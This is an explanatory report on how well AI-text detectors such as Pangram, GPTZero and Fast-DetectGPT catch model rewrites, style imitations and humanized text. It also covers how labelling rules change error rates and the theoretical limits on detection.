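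The benchmark included no commercial detectors and no large generators. Commercial detectors can do better on rewrites because their makers train them on edited text. *IdeaLens* reports that Pangram 4 flagged 94.3% of student essays that a model had rewritten while preserving the content, but only 42.8% of a separate collection of human documents that a model had paraphrased. A single detection rate for rewrites would therefore be a poor predictor of how Pangram performs on a new collection.

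### One set of abstracts and 23 models

How well detectors catch rewritten text also depends on which model rewrote it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 4,000 abstracts that *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. Twenty-three model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote each abstract. Fourteen were from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract.

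All 23 rewrites were usable for 3,955 of the papers. Nakajima and Mizuno trained RoBERTa classifiers on 80% of these papers and tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. They used other abstracts from the journal to set thresholds at which each classifier flagged 1% of human writing.

Classifiers trained on rewrites by the same model version they had to detect had a median detection rate of 99.9%. Journals receive text from a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also trained classifiers only on rewrites by earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, these classifiers caught at least 85% of rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026.

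| Detector | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same version | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Classifier trained on all 23 versions | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| Classifier trained on the company's earlier versions | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, at its own threshold | 93.5% | 20.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Detection rates did not fall steadily as models got newer. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward, but one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. Classifiers trained on the newest models, the three GPT-5.6 models, caught no more than 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The company that made the model mattered little, and a classifier trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's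 Llama 3.3.

Vocabulary accounts for much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each version used each word and compared every pair of versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two versions' word frequencies, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions share no words. Suppose two models use only the words "notably" and "importantly". If one writes "notably" 80% of the time and "importantly" 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse, the result is 0.28.

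The more two versions differed in vocabulary, the worse a classifier trained on one detected the other. The rank correlation over all 253 pairs was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, though this does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also differed more in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors than any other versions did. A journal could use this difference as an early warning that its detector may fail on a new model, because measuring it takes only a sample of the model's rewrites.

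Collecting rewrites from every version does not fully solve the problem. Each of the 23 classifiers flags about 1% of human abstracts. If a journal ran them all and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged, it would catch at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but it would also flag 11.9% of human abstracts. When the combined system was limited to flagging about 1% of human abstracts, it missed 16% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions missed 34%.

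Nakajima and Mizuno also tested four public detectors without training them on abstracts. At an FPR of 1%, the median detection rate across the 23 versions was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT, 2.5% for Binoculars, 0.5% for RADAR and 0.1% for OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. The highest rate for any detector on any version was 30.3%. A looser threshold would not have made them reliable, since their median AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.67. Fast-DetectGPT did better in ARB, but there it used a newer scoring model and was tested on rewrites by much weaker generators.

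Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of a model's rewrites, even though the researchers counted an "AI-assisted" label as a catch. Timing is one possible reason, since version 3.3 was released in May (Pangram, 2026), three months before Muse-Glimmer, but miss rates had no significant relationship with release date across all 23 versions.

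The amount of rewriting may matter too. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, Muse-Glimmer's rewrites were among the closest to the originals and GPT-5's were the furthest. Muse-Glimmer also kept the most numbers, 90% on average, while Llama 4 Maverick kept 75%. Two readers who compared 80 rewrites with their originals also noticed lost details, dropped hedges and added claims of significance. These changes in content could help a detector, so even this test may be slightly easier than one in which only the wording changes.

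Pangram Labs retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, so these figures do not describe its current product. They still show that a detector can have a very low FPR and miss four in five texts from one particular model.

Gentler instructions made detection harder. In a smaller trial with about 500 abstracts, classifiers trained on the same version caught a median of 97.3% of the two-step rewrites. The rate fell to 88.1% when the prompt asked the models to rewrite the abstract in academic language, and to 75.9% when it asked them to "improve the clarity and coherence of my writing". The lighter the edits, the less clear it is that a detector should flag the text.

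### How much editing makes a text AI

Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, take the strictest position and count a document as AI once a model has edited any of it. Their benchmark, OpAI-Bench, starts from 15,722 human-written student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. A model edits each document in eight cumulative steps. The first step polishes 15% of the sentences, which is enough for the document to count as AI. The fourth shortens sentences until the edits cover half of the document, and the eighth brings the total to 100%.

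Desai and colleagues apply the same rule to prose. In the training labels for Pangram Labs' EditLens, however, a text still counts as human if less than about 6% of its phrases have changed.

An invented paragraph of 50 words shows how far apart these rules are:

> My grandfather kept bees behind the garage for thirty years. Every August he gave each neighbour a jar, and every September half of them came back to complain about stings. He never apologised. He said the honey and stings came from the same place, and they should of taken both.

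Suppose the writer asks a chatbot to correct any mistakes in a 50-word paragraph, and it only changes "should of" to "should have" in the last sentence. OpAI-Bench would count the whole paragraph as AI because that sentence is now AI-edited. The benchmark also labels individual words, and it marks every word of an edited sentence as AI. It would therefore label 17 of the 50 words (34%) as AI, although the model changed only one (2%).

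To keep the arithmetic short, this example applies Pangram's rule to phrases of three words. The corrected paragraph has 48 of them, and three contain the new word: "they should have", "should have taken" and "have taken both". If matches had to be exact, the change would be 3/48, or 0.0625, just over the minimum. But Pangram Labs matches phrases by meaning, so all three would probably match the original phrases, as "they should have" would match "they should of". The change would then be zero, and the paragraph would count as human.

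Now suppose the writer asks for livelier prose, and the chatbot replaces the last two sentences:

> He didn't apologize. He liked to say that honey and stings were one bargain, and that anyone who accepted the honey had accepted the stings.

The paragraph now has 57 words and 55 phrases. The 28 phrases that fall entirely within the first two sentences are unchanged. If seven of the other 27 closely match phrases in the original, the change is 20/55, or 0.36.

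| Edit | Any use of a model counts | A minimum of change counts |
|---|---|---|
| "should of" becomes "should have" | AI | Human |
| Last two sentences replaced | AI | AI-edited |

The strict rule needs no cut-off, and it suits a competition or course that bans AI altogether, where one corrected word breaks the rules. But it is an impossible test for detectors when the edits are lightest. The corrected paragraph is identical to what a more careful writer would have written without help, so a detector must either miss the edit or flag the careful writer as well.

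Pangram's minimum avoids this, but a company that decides which edits count also influences how accurate its own product appears.

Published detection rates rise with the amount of editing. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a version of EditLens flagged 7.8% of texts with extremely minor AI polishing, 12.9% with minor polishing and 65.1% with major polishing. The same detector would therefore score much better on a benchmark that counts only major polishing as AI than on one that counts all three levels.

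Older detectors sometimes flag fewer essays after a model has edited them. In OpAI-Bench, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 16.3% of the untouched student essays but 7.9% of those in which a model had edited half of the sentences. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points to a similar result in the 2023 study of essays by non-native English speakers, where the share that detectors flagged fell from 61.3% to 11.6% after AI assistance. The share should have risen if those detectors had been responding to the model's involvement.

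Other researchers label rewrites by where the draft came from. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) treats an AI-edited human draft as human, and tests whether detectors can separate it from text written entirely by a model. The paper's own detector had an AUROC of 0.935 with unedited drafts. This fell to 0.881 for drafts with an edit ratio of 20–40%, 0.823 at 40–60% and 0.777 at 60–80%. The score falls because the detector increasingly mistakes the edited drafts for AI text, which would count as correct under the labeling rule in OpAI-Bench.

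The FPR a company reports depends on which labels count as an accusation. Pangram reports that version 3.0 labeled 0.0064% of human-written essays fully AI-generated, 0.013% moderately AI-assisted, and 0.14% lightly AI-assisted. A school that bans all AI use and acts on any of these labels would face an FPR of about 0.16%, roughly 25 times the rate for the "fully AI-generated" label alone.

A detector can also score the extent of AI editing instead of giving a verdict. *MixDetect* (2026) uses such a score and tested it on 86 essays that people had revised themselves. The average score was 0.011 both before and after the human revisions. When an AI edited the same essays, the average rose to 0.594, and every AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions of that essay. This suggests that the score doesn't simply respond to revision, though the sample is small.

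Ordinary revision changes the scores that many detectors give a text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing. The same edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. A higher score on a second draft is therefore weak evidence that the writer used AI between drafts.

### The same flags under two definitions

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* shows how much the choice of label can change an error rate. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refined each abstract and wrote a new one from the article. The researchers ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the results at a threshold of 0.5.

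The older abstracts are the clearest test, because their authors could not have used a chatbot. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals. Pangram flagged 197 of the model-refined versions (64.4%), and GPTZero flagged 115 (37.6%).

| | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| **If refined abstracts count as AI** | | |
| FPR on the 306 originals | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate on the 306 refined versions | 35.6% | 62.4% |
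| **If refined abstracts count as human** | | |
| FPR on all 612 texts | 32.2% | 18.8% |

Both halves of the table use the same detector output. If a journal forbids AI rewriting, Pangram flagged no one wrongly and missed about a third of the violations. If the journal permits it, Pangram wrongly flagged 32.2% of all authors in this mix. GPTZero does worse than Pangram under the first policy but wrongly flags fewer authors under the second. The direction of the change is general, but the 32.2% depends on half of the texts being refined. If a tenth of the authors had refined their text with a chatbot, the figure would be 6.4%.

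Both detectors were better at catching the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles. Pangram missed 2.6% of them and GPTZero missed 15.7%. Even these abstracts are hard to call entirely AI-generated, because they summarise human researchers' findings.

The study describes the refined abstracts as lightly edited and as representing the kind of help that guidelines allow. But its instructions to Gemini were to improve the prose, make it sound more human-like and change at least something, without limiting the changes to grammar. The 64.4% therefore can't be taken as the risk for someone who only uses a chatbot to correct punctuation.

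Evidence on minor corrections is mixed. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays after a model had made minor corrections. EditLens flagged 12.9% of texts after minor polishing. The detectors and texts were different, and a model asked for small corrections may make larger ones. Either figure would be too high for a university that allows students to use AI for proofreading.

Edited texts get flagged partly because models leave similar traces in them. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing and "consequently" 21 times as often. These words can show that a model worked on the prose, but not who did the research or worked out the argument.

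### Judging the ideas instead of the prose

In August 2026, Pangram classified an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, argued that what mattered was whether the piece reflected its author's original argument, which a detector can't determine from the prose.

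The researchers behind *IdeaLens* built a detector of the same name to judge ideas. They had no large collection of texts with known sources for the ideas, so they used labels for prose and removed the prose from the input:

1. They took a million English web documents of at least 500 words, all of which Pangram 3.3.2 had labelled either human or AI. They left out mixed documents and assumed that the ideas in the rest came from the same source as the words.
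2. A language model reduced each document to an outline. Each item in the outline has a role, such as "event account" or "evaluation", and a short description of what the passage says.
3. Another model paraphrased the outline to remove phrases copied from the document. After this step, Pangram 4 classified only 0.3% of the outline text from human documents as human, down from 8.5%.
4. They trained a network to predict Pangram's original label from the paraphrased outline.

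They also trained a second network, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. Any difference between the two networks should come from the outlines.

To test IdeaLens on human ideas in AI prose, the researchers had models write new documents from plans that ranged from just the topic of an existing human document to its full outline. For the reverse case, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories in person from outlines of AI-generated stories they had not read. The table gives the share of documents that each detector flagged as AI.

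| Text | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prose from a full human outline | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| AI prose from a full AI outline | over 96% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Human prose from an AI outline (50 stories) | 68% | 0% | 8% |
| The AI stories behind those outlines | 96% | 100% | 100% |

IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the prompt contained only the topic, which is reasonable because the model had to supply nearly all the ideas. Its flag rate fell most sharply when the plans began to specify what each passage should contain. So if a person gives a chatbot a topic and a structure but leaves it to fill in the content, IdeaLens would usually flag the result.

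IdeaLens also flagged only 0.5% of the student essays with minor AI corrections and 2.6% of the full AI rewrites, while Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% and 94.3%. Pangram's flags are not errors if the question is who wrote the words, but someone enforcing a rule about where the ideas came from would be wrong to rely on them.

The results on the 50 stories are less certain, because with a sample this small the true rate for IdeaLens could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Twelve of the 16 stories that it labelled human contain fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of their own. The correct label for such a story is debatable, since some of its ideas are human. Pangram probably flagged its four stories because they used character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara and Bellweather. This suggests that a detector of prose can also respond to content.

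The tests probably favour IdeaLens, because the writers and the models both worked from outlines like those the detector uses as input. The texts were therefore built around much of the information it needs. Few people plan their writing so systematically, and ideas that emerge over a long exchange with a chatbot may not belong to the person or the chatbot alone. The detector has only two labels, so it cannot mark an idea as shared.

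IdeaLens's training labels are another weakness. If a person worked out an argument and had a chatbot write it up, Pangram would probably have labelled the document AI, and IdeaLens would have learned to treat that person's ideas as a model's. IdeaLens rarely flagged human outlines, which suggests that such documents did not make up most of the training data, but their share is unknown.

An analysis of 90,000 outline items found that IdeaLens associates human ideas with details that affect the author's point, such as a memory-card hatch that can't be opened when the camera is on a tripod. It associates AI ideas with details that would fit any similar product, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", and with claims that go beyond the evidence or leave out the drawbacks. These differences are plausible, and IdeaLens flagged only one of 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT. But it could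 still misjudge a person's vague idea or a chatbot's specific one.

Schnell distinguishes between classifying a text as more human-like or machine-like and establishing how it was produced. IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's article a 98.3% probability of AI ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%. The researchers say this score is not direct evidence of how the article was produced. Chat logs or drafts could show whether Druckenmiller brought the argument to the chatbot or got it there, but Gigot offered neither.

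## Tests on AI text made to read like a human author

People who want AI text to pass for human writing can have a model imitate a particular author or run the model's output through a humanizer. In most tests of such text, a model supplied both the content and the wording, so a detector that calls the text human is wrong. By contrast, the correct label is disputed for human drafts that a model has rewritten.

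### Epoch AI's imitation test

Epoch AI's 2026 study compared three kinds of passage, each about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers: 33 bloggers, 33 short-fiction writers and 33 scientists. A coding agent copied five passages by each writer from archived sources dated before 2022, then checked each passage's wording and date against its source.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages for every author, an imitation and a plain version. For the imitation, the model received samples of the author's work and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the plain version, the same model wrote on that subject from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind. Each pair shares a model and a topic, so neither the model nor the topic can explain why a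 detector catches one passage and misses the other.

Epoch AI removed titles and headings because this formatting might have revealed a passage's source. GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the requested length, so the researchers cut its longer passages short at the end of a sentence. Those passages then ended mid-thought, so the researchers also trimmed the last sentences of other passages to keep abrupt endings from identifying GPT-5.5's writing.

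The detectors were Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's May 2026 model and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, all at their default settings. A "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage counted as a miss.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
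| Fiction imitations missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific imitations missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The overall miss rates depend heavily on the mix of genres. Pangram missed 2.5% of imitations in fiction and blogs combined, and GPTZero missed 4%, but each missed about a quarter of the imitations in scientific writing.

Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages, and those 16 make up more than half of its 30 misses. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Originality.ai did worse on GPT-5.5, missing 13 of its 33 scientific passages and 11 of its 33 blog posts.

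Originality.ai had a low miss rate on fiction, but it also wrongly flagged many pieces of human-written fiction, which suggests that its low miss rate may come partly from a tendency to call fiction AI. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human-written fiction, so such a tendency can't explain their results.

Epoch AI did not test why detectors miss scientific imitations so often. Papers follow strict conventions, which may make a model's usual style harder to detect. But the conventions can't be the whole reason, because Pangram and Originality.ai caught all 99 of the plain scientific passages, and GPTZero caught 98. The imitations may also have copied notation or citation habits from real papers.

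The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* points out that the three detectors share this weakness despite using different methods. Both it and Epoch AI describe GPTZero as measuring how predictable the words are. But Brinsa reports that GPTZero has switched to a trained network. If so, all three products are trained classifiers, and their shared weakness is less surprising.

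### How much the "Mixed" rule matters

If "Mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would fall from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. That means Pangram labeled about 18 imitations human and 12 mixed, while GPTZero labeled about 26 human and six mixed. Originality.ai has no "Mixed" label, so its count of 53 misses would not change.

Pangram's miss rate would be between 6.1% and 10.1% under the 50% cut-off that Desai and colleagues apply to its estimated AI share, depending on its estimates for the 12 mixed passages.

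The problem therefore appears under every rule, though its size varies. Even under the most lenient count, Pangram missed 18 imitations and none of the plain passages.

The lenient rule would also have added no false flags in this test, because neither detector returned "Mixed" for any human passage. It may add some elsewhere, as it did for GPTZero on old admissions essays. An editor could reasonably use "Mixed" as a reason to ask for drafts, but not as a finding of AI use.

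These figures are for products from June 2026. They cover only one kind of imitation, so a determined writer might get more text past a detector than these figures show.

### Closer imitations

One experiment suggests that the upper limit is much higher. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and graduates of creative writing programmes write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Some of the AI excerpts came from ordinary chatbots given instructions and examples, and others from versions of ChatGPT that each had extra training on one author's complete works.

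| Excerpts flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbots with instructions and examples | 97% | 91% |
| Models with extra training on the author | 3% | 0% |

The middle row matches Epoch AI's result for fiction, where Pangram caught 98 of 99 imitations from newer models. The bottom row shows that the same detector can fail almost completely on AI fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a high threshold of 0.9, so a lower one might have caught more. Newer versions of these year-old detectors could also do better.

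Readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from ordinary chatbots, and they liked excerpts less when the Pangram scores were higher. When the models had been given extra training, these readers preferred the AI excerpts for both style and quality. Clichés and similar habits explained about 16% of the link between detection scores and these readers' preferences before the extra training, and almost none of it afterwards. Pangram was probably detecting chatbots' default style, and had little left to detect once the extra training removed it.

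Chatbots can already get fairly close to a person's style without retraining. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) used data from people who had edited AI drafts to sound more like themselves. On a measure of style, their edits closed 24% of the gap between the AI draft and the writer's own work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 71% to 75% of the gap, and came closer than the human edit on about 80% of the 324 tasks. These percentages don't show how often the text would evade a commercial detector, because they come from a style measure.

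Imitating an author can reverse some of the clues a detector relies on, not just weaken them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, which paired literary and blog texts with AI imitations. In a hypothetical case, AI text normally contains fewer sentence fragments than human text, but a model imitating an author who likes fragments uses more of them than the author does. A detector that treats fragments as a sign of human writing would then rate the imitation as more human than the original.

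*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) reports the largest fall in scores, but it is a weaker study. Gemini rewrote 991 AI answers in the styles of 55 authors, and the median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. But 269 of the original answers had already scored below 20%. The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, and some repeated phrases from those writers' work. The study didn't include ordinary rewrites for comparison, so the fall can't be attributed to style alone.

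Every rewrite scored 0% for ten authors, but the average stayed above 50% for six, most of whom write explanatory prose about ideas, science or policy. Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot's detector may classify measured explanatory writing as AI-generated, whoever wrote it. They could test this by running the imitated authors' own writing through the detector.

### Humanizers and training on their output

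Machine paraphrasing defeated many early detectors. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reported that paraphrasing cut the AUROC of detectors based on word probabilities from 0.965 to 0.252. A value that far below 0.5 means the detectors usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than human writing.

In January 2025, Masrour and colleagues at Pangram Labs examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, and trained a detector on output from the more fluent ones. They also trained it on human essays run through the same tools and labelled as human, so that it would not treat a tool's traces as evidence that AI wrote the original. The table shows each detector's results on student essays at its default threshold.

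| Detector (January 2025) | AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram Labs, no humanized training text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs, with humanized training text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Training on humanized text seems to have raised the detection rate by 24 percentage points, but the false positive rate rose more than twelvefold. If a school received 900 human essays and 100 humanized AI essays, the first Pangram Labs detector would catch 73 of the AI essays and wrongly flag about two of the human essays. The second, trained on humanized text, would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 31, so nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

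Most of the gain came from flagging text more readily, which a lower threshold alone would have achieved. When the researchers set both detectors to an FPR of 5%, the first caught 95.7% of the humanized text and the second 98.3%, so training still removed more than half of the misses. Adding output from the worst humanizers to the training data raised the default FPR further, to 6%, probably because some of that output is garbled in ways that resemble clumsy human writing.

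Pangram Labs also built a humanizer to fool its own detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the humanized texts at its default threshold. The humanizer also lowered the quality of the writing. GPT-4o rated the humanized version more fluent than the original only 14% of the time, compared with 26% for the best commercial tools.

Light rewording can even make AI text easier to detect. When Baidya and colleagues had a small open model lightly reword ChatGPT's answers, no detector's AUROC fell on either of their two collections. Heavier rewording cut one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. It mostly moved scores towards the threshold rather than deep into the human range, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed texts but wrongly flagged more human text.

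Later results for Pangram vary by type of text. Disguising AI text had little effect on its detection in *IdeaLens* and in the 2025 test on six genres, but it failed on humanized scientific abstracts. Science was also Pangram's weakest genre in Epoch AI's test, so good results on essays and reviews are weak evidence that it would work for a scientific journal.

Other detectors seem to remain easy to fool. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability of human authorship was 0.60 or more for nine of the humanizers and below 0.20 for the other two. These averages can hide a good detector, because the average would still be 0.71 if two detectors correctly scored every text 0 and the other five scored every text 1.

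Wang and colleagues also ran five detectors on American government prose that an open humanizer had reworded. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the human originals, Binoculars flagged 8% of the humanized text and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question, flagged 57%. But at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI, an error rate far too high for use on students.

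Humanizers also often damage the content. Commercial tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, depending on the tool. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but the range was still 11% to 58% for numbers and names alone. A wrong date or garbled name doesn't prove that someone used a humanizer, but an editor can check it against a source, unlike a detector's score.

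### A limit on every detector

If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could work, however well its makers trained it. Sadasivan and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula that uses the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. As *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it,

TV = max over E of |P(AI text is in E) − P(human text is in E)|

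Here E is any set of texts, and the TV is the largest possible gap between the share of AI text in E and the share of human text in E. It is 0 if the model produces each text as often as people do, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Suppose an assignment allowed only four possible essays:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human submissions | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
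| Share of AI submissions | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The best set to flag is C and D, which contains 70% of the AI submissions and 30% of the human ones, so the total variation distance is 0.4.

Any detector's flagged texts form a set of this kind, so its detection rate can't exceed its FPR by more than the TV. The AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, is the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR. If the detection rate is as high as it can be at every FPR, the area gives the formula:

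AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For the four essays, the formula gives an upper limit on AUROC of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. The best possible detector, which ranks the essays from A to D, has an AUROC of 0.75, so even the best detector may not reach the limit.

The ceiling matters most when a school can tolerate few false accusations. To catch 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1%, a detector needs a TV distance of at least 0.89 between human and AI text, which corresponds to an AUROC ceiling of 0.994. A ceiling slightly below that looks almost perfect but still rules out this modest target.

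### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but reply that a detector often has more than one text to judge, and small differences add up over many samples. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

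Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's texts and 45% of human texts, and the two are otherwise identical. The TV for one text is 0.1, and a detector that looks for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. If the detector counts how many texts in a collection contain the phrase, its AUROC rises to about 0.67 with ten texts and 0.92 with a hundred. It would need about 320 texts to catch 90% of AI collections at an FPR of 1%. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV would quadruple the number.

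Longer texts help in the same way, since each sentence is another sample. In experiments with older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, Chakraborty and colleagues found that detectors' AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 as passages grew longer. Giving one classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered the scores, but they still rose with length.

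The reply works well for a website or a social media account with thousands of posts, but less well for a teacher with one essay. If each sentence in the essay were as weak a clue as the phrase in the example, a detector would need 320 sentences, or more than 6,000 words. Sentences on one topic also resemble each other, and the paper's extension to dependent samples requires more samples. Collecting a student's essays from a whole year would help only if the student wrote all of them the same way. A student who used a chatbot for two essays out of ten would fit neither of the cases the mathematics covers.

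### What the formula leaves open

Neither paper measured the TV for a current model, and nobody can calculate it directly because there are too many possible texts. The TV also has no single value for "AI text", because it depends on the model, the request, the genre, the length and the human writers used for comparison.

Detector tests give a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, because the TV must be at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Epoch AI's samples, Pangram caught every plain AI passage and flagged no human ones, so the TV between those two kinds of text must be close to 1. For the imitations, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.90 overall and 0.75 for scientific writing. For the specially trained models that imitated award-winning authors, Pangram's 3% detection rate gives a minimum of only 0.03. That result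 doesn't show whether these imitations are nearly indistinguishable from human prose or Pangram just had not learned the differences.

The prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that more advanced models produce text with a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive and support it with two experiments. One used artificial sequences of three tokens, and the other compared four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. Grouping can hide differences between texts but can't create them, so a shrinking distance between the grouped texts doesn't prove that the full distance shrank.

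Three years later, the default prose of much stronger models is still easy to recognise. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and clear, and that training can give them a distinctive style however capable they become. The assumption is more plausible for models deliberately trained to write like a particular person, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues also considered.

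## Direct comparisons of general models and specialised detectors

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a professor at Texas A&M University gave several students zeroes because ChatGPT said it had written their papers. *AI Has an Eye for AI*, by the blogger n8programs, recounts this case and that of a teacher at the University of San Francisco who advised colleagues to paste student work into ChatGPT and ask whether it was the author. The teacher later blogged about how many false positives this produced. A chatbot has no memory of the texts it has generated for other people, so it can only judge from style and content, as a human reader would.

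n8programs tested a range of general models on 50 human and 50 AI passages from a public Pangram Labs dataset, asking for a one-word answer with no reasoning beforehand. The early models did no better than chance, with GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring 49% and GPT-4 52%. Among models from spring and summer 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62%, Claude Opus 4 69% and GPT-4.1 71%. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models scored above 90%.

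Desai and colleagues cite studies of older models by Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) and Russell and colleagues (2025). These found that prompted general-purpose models did worse than trained detectors and showed label bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the text.

### A test on private writing

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a comparison titled *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?* on September 30, 2026, and summarises it in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. The "bitter lesson" is a well-known argument that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat specialised ones.

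The test used 494 private writing samples: 247 human documents and 247 rewrites by AI models prompted to keep the author's voice. Vals AI checked that each rewrite changed more than half of the original word sequence. This design largely avoids both contamination and disputes over whether a model wrote the prose.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a balanced accuracy of 98.38%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 95.75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts that a system detects and the share of human texts that it correctly clears. The test used equal numbers of AI and human texts, so these scores correspond to 8 errors in 494 texts for Opus 5.5 and 21 for Astra. A difference of 13 errors on the same texts is unlikely to be due to chance.

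Balanced accuracy does not show how many of the errors were false accusations. If all eight of Opus 5.5's errors were, its false positive rate (FPR) would be 3.2%. If none were, its true FPR could still be as high as 1.2% under the 3/n rule. The test is good evidence that a general-purpose model can recognise rewritten text it has never seen, but it is too small to show that the model is safe to use for accusing people.

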